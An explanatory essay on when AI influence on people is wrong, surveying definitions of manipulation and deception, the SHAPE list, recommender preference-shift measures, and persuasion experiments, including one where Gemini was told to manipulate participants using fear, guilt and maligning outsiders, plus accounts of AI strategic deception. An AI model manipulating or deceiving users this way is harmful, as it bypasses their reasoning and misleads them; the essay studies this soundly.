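# When an AI's Influence on People Is Wrong: The Reasons and How to Apply Them

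## What influence is and why most of it is acceptable

The ethics of influence is the study of when one agent may change what another believes, wants or does. Philosophers came to the subject mainly through questions about medical consent, advertising and politics, such as whether a doctor may steer a patient towards an operation or whether an advertisement tampers with people's desires. Software now raises the same questions on a larger scale, because ranking algorithms and chatbots influence much of what people read, buy and decide.

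Influence is an action by one agent that causes a change in another. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) adopt this definition in *SHAPE* and point out that it covers every causal relationship between agents, and so all human communication. A teacher influences a pupil by explaining fractions, and a friend influences someone looking for a flat by mentioning that the one they want to rent is damp. A news feed influences a reader when it puts a flood warning above the football results and the reader takes a different road to work as a result.

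The influence in these cases isn't wrong. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) borrows a similar case from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a passenger warns a driver of an obstacle in the road. The passenger influences the driver, and nobody would object. Failing to influence someone can even be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses the work of the philosopher Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness as the vice of influencing others too much. She considers it the opposite vice to keep useful advice to oneself or let a drunk guest drive home.

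The news feed has to put something first, so any order its designers choose will steer the reader. Defenders of nudges (changes in how options are presented that steer choice without forbidding any option or greatly changing its price) make the same point about cafeterias, which must put some food at eye level. This is a good reason to deny that steering is wrong as such, but a poor defence of any particular order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another. A man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors still does something wrong.

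Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues start from a presumption that fits all of these cases, which is that influence is acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrongful. Anyone who objects to a system's influence therefore has to name that property, because showing that the system changed someone's mind is not enough.

Two kinds of software matter most here. A recommender system, such as the one behind YouTube's suggestions, selects and ranks what users see, usually by predicting their behaviour. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, generates text in reply to a user. People readily treat this text as if someone meant it, according to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025). That helps explain why they so easily describe chatbots with words like "persuade" and "deceive", but the impression is not evidence that the system means anything. Some researchers define influence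 as purposeful. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents affect one another, covers only strategic and deliberate steering towards an intended outcome. A broader definition that doesn't require purpose has a practical advantage, because an evaluator can establish that a feed changed its readers before settling whether a feed can intend anything.

A measured change in people's views is little evidence of whether the influence on them was wrong, as an experiment at Google DeepMind illustrates. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants gave their view on a question of public policy, finance or health, then either discussed it with the model or read static cards. Both the chats and the cards favoured one side. Participants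 then gave their view again and made small decisions with real consequences, some involving money. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in the chats. For some participants they told it to use manipulative tactics, and for others they told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

The researchers called their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a trick or a decent argument might have changed a participant's mind. They also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it changed minds. The study used short exchanges with people from crowd-working platforms, so this result may not hold over months of use. Still, it suggests that the size of a change is weak evidence of what kind of influence caused it.

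### Kinds of influence

Suppose a doctor wants a reluctant patient to take a drug. She might go through the trial results and side effects and answer his questions. This is rational persuasion, which is influence through facts and arguments that the target (the person whose beliefs or choices are at stake) can assess. Or she might falsely tell him that a scan has found a tumour. This is deception, traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to believe something you think is false.

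She might instead let him see that she will be annoyed if he refuses. This makes refusing less appealing but still leaves him the choice, and philosophers sometimes call it pressure. If she dwells on how his father died until he is too frightened to think about anything else, many people would call it manipulation. That category is disputed, but it is usually distinguished from both rational persuasion and coercion, and the word usually implies criticism. Finally, she could threaten to have him locked up unless he swallows the pill, a form of coercion that leaves him no acceptable alternative.

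Kiener's *Coercion* describes the usual way to distinguish coercion from ordinary bargaining. A threat proposes to make someone worse off if they don't comply, as in a robber's "Your money or your life", while an offer proposes to make them better off if they do, as with a job at a wage. Many theorists hold that only threats coerce, but some think an offer can too when the other person has no other options.

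Rational persuasion has the best reputation of the five and usually deserves it, but it can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps pressing good arguments on a person who has every right to decide alone and has made clear that they are unwelcome. That seems like too much influence, though hardly like manipulation.

The borders between these kinds of influence are much less settled than the examples suggest. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in an early book on informed consent, used almost exactly the case of the displeased doctor and classed it as manipulation. AI researchers also draw the lines in incompatible ways. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. *Inter-Agent Influence* sorts influence into persuasion, deception and coercion, with no separate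 category for manipulation, and counts "framings" as a means of persuasion. A slanted framing that exploits a known bias could therefore be persuasion under the *Inter-Agent Influence* scheme and harmful manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' scheme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence in practice. To understand a claim that a model "manipulated" its users in a test, readers need to know what the testers counted as manipulation.

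### The SHAPE list

Lists of specific objections avoid some of this trouble. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues compiled one for people who design systems that influence others. They collected reasons why influence might be wrong from the literature in moral philosophy and computer science, grouped them, discussed and added to them, and regrouped them into five families: secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (SHAPE). "Exogeneity" refers to exogenous interests, meaning the goals of someone other than the target. The table lists all twelve reasons, with examples mostly based on the paper's.

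| Group | Influence might be unethical if ... | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | the target is not fully aware of the intent to influence | A faked video aims to shift public opinion, and its viewers do not know this |
| Secrecy | the target is not fully aware of the means | Users know that a feed maximises their time on the site, but not that it does so partly by suggesting conspiracy content |
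| Harm | it causes harm | A chatbot produces a defamatory falsehood |
| Agency | it removes options | A self-driving car will not take the route its driver wants |
| Agency | it imposes conditional costs or offers | A group makes refusal cost a member some of their standing |
| Agency | it occurs without consent | An advertiser targets people who never agreed to it |
| Agency | it bypasses reason | A source repeats a claim until it feels true |
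| Agency | the target cannot resist it | Someone gets their way through flattery or seduction |
| Privacy | it breaches an assumed contract about personal information | A recommender infers a user's sexuality or mental health and selects content accordingly |
| Privacy | it is implicated in mass surveillance | A company gathers data on a whole population, whose members then become easier to steer |
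| Exogeneity | it serves exogenous interests over the target's own | An outsider tampers with a feed to favour a candidate who does not represent its users' interests |
| Exogeneity | it gives one group power over another | A few people steer a large population through many small effects of a popular recommender |

The second column uses the word "might" because, for most of the groups, the paper itself gives cases where the feature is present and the influence seems fine. A rehabilitation robot that hides a stroke patient's true progress may help the patient recover. A surgeon's cut is a harm. People who follow a recipe or a set curriculum give up some agency on purpose, and an employer who pays a salary makes a conditional offer. So finding a listed feature is a reason for a designer to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself show that the influence is wrong.

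Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say their search was extensive but unstructured, not a systematic review, and they claim only that their list covers the objections writers raise most often. An influence that matches none of the twelve descriptions could still be wrong. How often scholars raise an objection is also poor evidence of its strength, so the list works better as a prompt for inspection than as a theory of wrongful influence.

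The authors also admit that the categories overlap and that their arrangement is partly subjective. For instance, people are less likely to scrutinize an influence when its intent is hidden, so secrecy can be one way of bypassing reason. A recommender that exploits inferred health data breaches privacy, but the fault could equally be described as missing consent. Making an option burdensome enough can effectively remove it. Someone who uses the table as a checklist may therefore tick three boxes for a single fault, so the number of ticks is a bad measure of how wrong an influence is.

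The intended use is more modest than scoring. A team building a product on a language model would go through the reasons one by one, note where each arises, and list what needs fixing. The paper suggests that the problems in such a product could include feedback loops that users do not understand and the use of personal data to keep users coming back.

### What makes influence manipulative, and what makes it wrong

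Manipulation is not among the twelve reasons. The term is among the most contested, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues decline to stipulate definitions of contested terms. It also combines two questions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong, and why it is wrong when it is. The encyclopedia's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* likewise separates what counts as a lie from whether a particular lie is wrong.

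Few people would accept what follows from defining manipulation as every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and also holding that manipulation is always wrong. Dressing up for a job interview would be wrong, because one smart outfit gives an employer almost no rational evidence about the applicant. Graphic warnings about smoking that tell smokers nothing new would also be wrong.

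Clear cases of manipulation can also seem justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Similarly, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" acts legitimately, even though the threat counts as coercion on several of the accounts that Kiener reviews.

The philosopher Allen Wood objects to defining manipulation as wrong, the way murder is defined as wrongful homicide, because that would make the word useless in moral argument. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, apply his objection to technology. People who ask what is wrong with social media often hear that it is manipulative, which sounds informative. If "manipulative" already meant "wrongful", the answer would mostly repeat the complaint. The objection is persuasive, at least for anyone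 who wants to give a company or a regulator a reason that they do not already accept.

The inference also fails in the other direction. *Introduction and overview of chapters* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022), from a volume on online manipulation, warns that a technology may be wrong because it coerces people, even if it manipulates no one, and that some designs are merely very annoying.

The two questions are connected. If manipulation turned out to be closely related to deception, whatever is wrong with deception would probably be wrong with manipulation too. But philosophers have not agreed on an answer to the identification question. The main proposals are that manipulation bypasses reason, that it tricks people, and that it pressures them, and some philosophers doubt that any definition will fit all the cases. People who have to judge chatbots now need a way to do so without an agreed definition.

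Anne Barnhill, a philosopher who works on applied ethics, argues that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than finding the "specific feature(s) of the influence that sparks the charge of manipulation" and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

Suppose someone complains that a video service's autoplay is manipulative. Most viewers know what autoplay does, so a theorist who thinks manipulation must be hidden will reject the label, while one who counts pressure as manipulation may accept it. On Barnhill's approach, that disagreement can be set aside for now. The person may mean that the next episode starts before they have decided to watch it, or that the feature increases the company's viewing figures but reduces their sleep. An investigator can check both complaints, and they call for different remedies. A prompt before each episode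 would address the first, while the second might require the company to change what it optimises for.

Barnhill's advice has a drawback for regulators, as Cardiff University's post shows. They cannot examine every design one at a time, so they need general categories such as manipulation, which group together cases that look very different on the surface. As a middle course for the law, Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation and argues that an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. Barnhill's method is better for judging a single system, though it only identifies the feature in dispute and doesn't settle whether that feature is wrong.

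The following sections apply her method in order. They first cover what the AI changed, since without a change there is nothing to judge. They then cover the features people complain about, starting with concealment, and finally who is responsible and how to weigh the reasons against one another.

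## Establish what the AI changed

Suppose a woman moves most of her savings into a risky fund a week after asking a chatbot about investments, and her brother complains that the chatbot talked her into it. His complaint is partly a claim about cause, that she would have left her money where it was without the conversation. If she had already chosen the fund before the chat, he may still object to what the chatbot told her, but he can't blame it for her investment.

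A training incentive is a good reason to test whether an AI changed something, but it can't replace the test. A behaviour has a training incentive when it tends to raise the score that training maximises, whether or not anyone wanted the behaviour. For example, a video recommender scored on viewing time has an incentive to shift viewers towards tastes that are easy to satisfy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that a system may never act on such an incentive, perhaps because it had too little data or training.

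The test needs to specify whether it measures a belief, a desire or an action, because a system can change one of these without changing the others. The woman may have come to believe that the fund would do well, or to enjoy risk more than she used to, or she may have moved the money without much change in either. A question about expected returns would measure her belief, a series of choices between safe and risky options would measure her desire for risk, and bank records would show whether she moved the money.

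The test also needs a comparison, because nobody can observe the same woman's week both with and without the chat. Comparing people who chose to use the chatbot with people who didn't is unreliable, since those who ask about investments are probably already thinking of moving money. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who talks to the chatbot. If the groups are large, they will be similar in wealth, age and appetite for risk, so a clear difference between them afterwards is probably due to the chatbot. But this difference is only an average, so it can't show that the chatbot changed this woman's mind, and it could be zero even if the chatbot pushed people in opposite directions.

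### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is what the person would have believed, wanted or done without the influence being judged. The easiest baseline to measure is the person's earlier state, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after they use the system. But people often change their minds for unrelated reasons, and many of the changes a system does cause are welcome, as when a news feed tells readers about a recent event. This baseline can also miss an effect entirely. If a feed sustains a teenager's interest in extreme dieting that would otherwise have faded by the summer, the teenager will give the same answers in September as in March.

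Comparing users with people who have no system at all avoids both problems, but it is hard to arrange. In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned active US users of the social network X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions on policy became more conservative. Switching in the other direction had little effect on people's views, according to Nature Asia.

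An experiment that only switched the algorithm off could have missed its political influence. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms did this and found no political effects. Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by what users did while the algorithm was on. It led them to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. So taking a system away from someone who has used it for years doesn't show what they would have been like if they had never used it. A chronological feed is also a kind of system, since it favours whoever posts most often.

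The third candidate is the change that would have happened naturally. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call the earlier state a "very crude" baseline and propose this one as an improvement. They estimate how a person's preferences would drift if a recommender picked items at random, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. They then measure how far the real system's effect departs from that drift. In their model, a list of numbers *u* describes a user's preferences at a given time, another list *x* describes the item the user picks, and multiplying the two together gives the value of that item to that user. The distance between the system's effect and the natural drift is

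$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{system}} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{natural}}\right]$$

At each moment *t*, the formula compares how much a user values the item they picked under the system with how much they would have valued it given the preferences they would otherwise have developed. Suppose someone picks an angry political video that they value at 0.9 but would have valued at 0.2 with those other preferences. That choice adds 0.7 to the distance. The distance stays small if a feed mostly shows people things they would have liked anyway.

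In simulations, a recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement drove all the users' preferences towards the same point, when they would have drifted the other way on their own. On the measure, this recommender scored 35% worse than one that served only immediate tastes, which scored 40% worse than one penalised for shifting preferences. Because the users were simulated, the results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not how much any actual feed shifts its users' preferences.

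Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their approach will flag some harmless systems. A feed that introduces someone to chess would look suspicious if they would never have come across it by themselves. A worse problem is that the approach can favor harmful systems. If a man is drifting towards heavy gambling, a recommender that goes along with the drift gets a good score and one that interrupts it gets a bad one. Natural change isn't always good, and comparing against a baseline can't settle whether a person's old or new preferences should count, because that is a question about autonomy.

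Each baseline can mislead, so the sensible choice depends on the complaint. If someone complains that a company chose a bad ranking for its feed, the most useful comparison is with another ranking it could have used, because the company had to put something first. If the complaint is that a chatbot talked someone into something, the comparison should be with what that person would have done instead of chatting, which may well have been a web search or a call to a friend.

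### How often a system tries, and how often people change

Evaluators of manipulation measure two things that are easy to confuse: propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much people change after dealing with it. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in the Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of topic and country, with 3,749 participants in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. They randomly assigned about a third of the participants to the cards, a third to a version of the model told to manipulate, and a third to a version told not to deceive. Both versions had a hidden goal.

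Participants gave their views on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a view as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the chat or cards favoured. They counted it as strengthened if it started on the favoured side, or exactly at the midpoint, and moved at least half the remaining distance to the favoured end of the scale.

They also offered participants two ways to act. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser and stake a bonus on their strategy. In the health experiments, participants chose between two food supplements, and could ask to see an adviser and trade their bonus for a trial supply. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants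 learned at the end.

The percentages below follow from the counts that the researchers published. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the card group.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Chat, told not to deceive | Chat, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | View flipped | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Public policy | View strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Public policy | Signed petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
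| Public policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | View flipped | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance | View strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance | Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance | Staked bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health | View flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health | View strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health | Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Bought trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

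The chats had their largest effects in finance, where they nearly doubled the share of people who switched funds. They changed beliefs more than actions. In health, neither chat had a significant effect on what people did, and the model told not to deceive strengthened fewer views than the cards did.

These comparisons depend heavily on the cards. The cards were one-sided too, so the study measures how much a slanted chat adds to slanted reading, which is probably less than the whole effect of the chat. No group answered twice without seeing either the cards or the chat. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. This may partly explain why the chatbot did poorly on health, so the health results alone don't show that the model was bad at changing minds.

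The country comparisons need similar care because they pool the card and chat groups. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, for example, they were more willing to act even though fewer of them strengthened their views. These results show that people in different countries respond differently to the whole exercise, but not how much of the difference is due to the chatbot.

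Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and maligning a group of outsiders. The model told to manipulate used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its responses, and the model told not to deceive did so in 8.8%. In separate conversations with simulated users, a model told only to help people decide used such tactics in 1.9% of its responses. The difference between 8.8% and 1.9% suggests that a hidden goal makes manipulative tactics more common even when nobody asks for them.

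The counts are rough. The judging model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones.

In the policy experiments, the model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other model, but the two models did not differ significantly on any outcome. The instruction to manipulate did seem to matter in health and finance, where it strengthened more views. In health, it also raised the share of flipped views from 41% to 55%. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether the tactics produced those differences.

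They also looked for links between tactics and outcomes. People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it maligned outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because nobody assigned the tactics at random. If the model used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, guilt would look ineffective even if it helped a little.

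Tests without human participants can give a very different impression. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in 1,000 scenarios and found that higher manipulation scores were strongly correlated with lower user resistance (about −0.89). But GPT-4o played the user in every conversation, and a version of GPT-4o was also the judge, so the correlation may mostly reflect how GPT-4o predicts people will give in. Such a test is an inexpensive way to find out which models use manipulative tactics, but the DeepMind results are better evidence of how those tactics affect people.

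### AI against expert persuaders

The DeepMind study compared a chatbot with a set of cards, whereas *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age, before and after talking to a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person.

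The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically each held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table gives average effects in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
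|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching did not significantly improve their results. No individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

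In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. In the version of the paper released in June, the AI increased the average gift by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence, a gap of 10.8 pence. In a later revision, the gap is 14.7 pence.

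The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37, and across all the groups, those that made more claims tended to change more minds. The restriction cut length, speed and facts together, so the experiment can't show that the facts gave the AI its lead, though that is plausible.

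The comparison is also limited to typed chat, so it doesn't show that an AI would outperform canvassers working face to face, as they normally do. In the chats, canvassers couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

### What a measured effect leaves open

A lead of several points over champion debaters doesn't show that the AI wronged anyone, though it alarms many people. If the AI changed minds by giving people more relevant facts than a human could type, much of its influence may have been ordinary rational persuasion. But the facts may also have been wrong or one-sided. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. An accurate model and an inaccurate one could both move people by ten points, so the size of the shift doesn't show whether the facts were accurate.

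A small effect doesn't show that a system is acceptable either. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome, and hold that trying to bypass someone's reasoning is objectionable even when it fails. A developer should fix a chatbot that tells a thousand people a lie, even if none of them believes it. Propensity is therefore worth measuring separately from efficacy. Evidence of propensity can support a complaint about what a system tries to do, but a complaint about what it did to people needs evidence of efficacy.

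These effects are hard to extrapolate to ordinary life. In the DeepMind policy experiments, participants couldn't leave the browser window, so they had no chance to check what the chatbot told them. The funds and supplements were invented, so nobody had prior experience of them. Hackenburg's participants were paid to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a political chatbot for that long unpaid. A message's reach may also matter more than its persuasiveness. And an AI conversation may replace a leaflet or an argument with a relative that would have moved the person about as far. In that case, its net effect would be much smaller than the measured one.

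Effects also fade over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back, typically ten months after the earlier policy conversations and about five months after the later ones. The AI's average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk substantially.

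Laboratory experiments may also understate an assistant's influence. These experiments tested single conversations with strangers, whereas many people talk to the same assistant every day, trust it, and tell it things they tell nobody else. Neither study tested whether small effects add up over months of such use. The experiment on X lasted seven weeks in people's normal surroundings and found changes that lasted after the algorithm was gone from their feeds. A developer who wants to know what an assistant does to its regular users would need a similar trial, with a follow-up long after it ends.

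## Check for concealment and deception

Suppose a navigation app sends a driver home by a slightly slower road because a restaurant there has paid for passing traffic. She knows that the app picks her route, but the company has hidden its intent to benefit the restaurant. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) gives a similar example. Its author, the philosopher Christian Tarsney, admits that he relies on such apps so blindly that one could easily steer him past particular billboards.

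Suppose a mattress shop's chatbot openly tells a customer that it is trying to sell him a mattress. It infers from his messages that he is anxious about his health, and it words its pitch to play on that anxiety. He knows the chatbot's aim but not its method, so he needs a different remedy from the driver. A "sponsored route" label would resolve the driver's complaint, but a "sales assistant" label wouldn't help the customer because he already knows the chatbot is selling to him.

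### Manipulation as hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their definition, which requires that the target is not consciously aware of the influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. Under the second condition, a driver who could tap the route and read who had paid for it would not be under hidden influence, even if she never tapped. Disclosing the payment deep in the terms of service probably wouldn't be enough, since few drivers would find it.

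This view explains why manipulation seems opposed to reason: people can't think critically about an influence they haven't noticed. The view also fits ranking algorithms, because users rarely see how they work.

A check for concealment can miss a lot of manipulation, because much of it happens in the open. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the nagging or the wish for a phone, and people who are being guilt-tripped usually know what the other person wants. If a companion chatbot answers every goodbye with a message about how lonely it will be, the user can see what the message is for, but many people would still call it manipulative.

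Some philosophers reply that manipulators need only hide their intent. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that they could plausibly deny their real intentions. Neither view accounts for nagging, which works even when the intent is obvious. Tarsney also rejects covertness as a requirement, because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know they are being manipulated.

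The objection shows that manipulation can't be defined as hidden influence, but it doesn't make concealment acceptable. On Barnhill's approach, an investigator can object to the hidden sponsor without deciding whether the app is manipulative. But the investigator shouldn't clear a system just because it hides nothing, since open pressure raises its own problems.

### The disclosure test

The encyclopedia also quotes the philosopher Alan Strudler, who thinks an influence is manipulative if it has its desired effect "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. This suggests testing whether the influence would still work if the target knew about it. The driver would probably take the faster road if she knew about the restaurant's payment, so the app's influence depends on her ignorance. A reader who learns that an editor put a flood warning first because floods are dangerous will still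 avoid the flooded road.

Designers can run this test in their heads before they launch anything, but it passes some wrongful influence and fails some acceptable influence. Nagging passes, and so does every threat, since a threat works only if the victim knows about it. Some biases may also survive disclosure. There is evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die, and explaining this effect to them may not remove it. Disclosure can even backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which disclosure led people to give biased advice too much weight, or to feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

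Some harmless influences fail the test. In a detective game, a chatbot might play a murderer who lies to the player, and the lies would stop working if she knew who the murderer was. She wants to be fooled, so her consent probably removes the objection.

The test's result also depends on what the target gets to know. If that includes knowing that a claim is false, every honest mistake would fail the test, because nobody goes on believing what they know to be false. The test should therefore cover only aims and methods. But then a chatbot that invents a court case may pass, since it may have no hidden aim to reveal, even though its user ends up believing the case is real. Judging that chatbot requires an account of deception.

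### Deception by systems that may not have intentions

Cohen (2017) argues in *Manipulation and Deception* that the traditional definition of deception, intentionally causing a belief that you think is false, covers too much. One of his examples is a seller who makes a house smell of fresh pine because the scent leads buyers to overestimate its value. The seller intends the false belief but makes no claim about the house by scenting it, so Cohen classes the trick as manipulation rather than deception, and he thinks deception is normally worse. He would presumably say the same of a developer who gives a chatbot a calm, assured voice so that users overrate its accuracy. That seems lenient if users are asking for medical advice, though the tone of voice is not itself a false statement.

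The definition is also hard to apply to language models, because philosophers dispute whether a model can intend or believe anything. Tarsney adds that even if they agreed, it would be hard to tell what a particular model believed or intended, because the instincts and experience people use to judge one another's minds don't carry over to software.

Sometimes a human's intention is enough to establish deception, as when a scammer uses a model to write phishing emails. But when a model hallucinates (states an invented fact as true) and so slanders a real person, perhaps no one intended to deceive. A political campaign might also send AI-written text messages containing false claims that nobody on its staff knows about.

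One solution is to judge deception by what the system does instead of what it believes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts a definition by Ward and colleagues to do this. An algorithm deceives someone if it causes them to accept a false proposition and does not act as though that proposition were true. Suppose a booking agent tells a customer that no cheaper seats are left, then buys one of those seats for another client. An investigator could find the deception in its logs without having to establish what the agent believed. The definition also covers strategic omissions and statements that are technically true but misleading. But someone has to decide which propositions are false, and this is hardest on the contested political questions where people worry most about AI's influence.

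### Tarsney's alternative

Tarsney calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move a listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the relevant information available to the public and has had enough time to think about it. He doesn't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could put people in something close to them and find out what they believe.

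For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability that the listener gives to "yes" before hearing the statement, *p′* the probability she gives afterwards, and *q* the probability she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The statement is deceptive if it tends to increase her distance from *q*:

$$|p' - q| > |p - q|$$

Tarsney gives the example of a carmaker that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a rival won one from a more credible organisation. Suppose an AI shopping assistant does this. A buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the advertised car is safer than the rival's. With all the information she would say 30%, but hearing about the award raises her estimate to 80%. Her distance from the semi-ideal answer grows from 20 points to 50, so the statement is deceptive even though it is true. A statement can also deceive by overshooting. If she would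 have settled on 60% and the assistant takes her from 50% to 90%, it moves her in the right direction but leaves her three times as far from the semi-ideal answer.

Human advertisers routinely choose their facts like this, and most people tolerate it. Tarsney argues that AI should meet a stricter standard. Mild deception between humans does limited damage because people expect it and can adjust for it, and because they are roughly equal in intelligence and communication skill. AI weakens both protections. It can write individual messages to millions of people, may find ways to mislead that nobody has learned to expect, and may become as trusted as navigation apps. Tarsney also quotes Evans and colleagues, who argue that strict rules could be easier to enforce on AI than on people, and that protecting an AI's right to lie may matter less than protecting a person's.

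The evidence supports part of this argument. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed more minds than champion debaters, so rough equality no longer seems a safe assumption in typed conversation. Tarsney's standard is harder to enforce, because applying it takes a great deal of work. Evaluators would have to measure what people believe before they use a system, what they believe afterwards, and what they would endorse after something close to semi-ideal study. The persuasion experiments described earlier included only the first two measurements.

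Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model this way would take at least thousands of hours of human work. He therefore proposes "defensive systems", AI programs that would add missing context to what other models write. He would also require AI-written content to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the unedited output.

Some people would still believe a myth about vaccines after reading everything available. Because Tarsney relies on the listener's own judgement, his standard would count an accurate correction as deceptive if it changed such a person's mind. He chose a subjective standard because he doesn't want developers or regulators to decide what people ought to believe. That worry is reasonable, but an evaluator should probably check accuracy as well.

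Critics in 2026 have focused on honest mistakes. In the draft paper *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann imagines a model that has picked up from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. The model tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum as proof. This is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, although the answer matches the model's own representation of the facts. Thormann objects that the definition also covers hallucinations and sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with their users), which may be only a habit that training rewarded.

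Thormann calls something "strategic deception" only when a system makes a claim it represents as false, and does so because it has the goal of getting the listener to believe it. He avoids the dispute about machine minds by using the terms "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", which he defines by their role in guiding behaviour. The definitions are so loose that even a thermostat has both. He argues that a system capable of strategic deception is more dangerous than one that only makes mistakes, because it can tailor its falsehoods to each listener.

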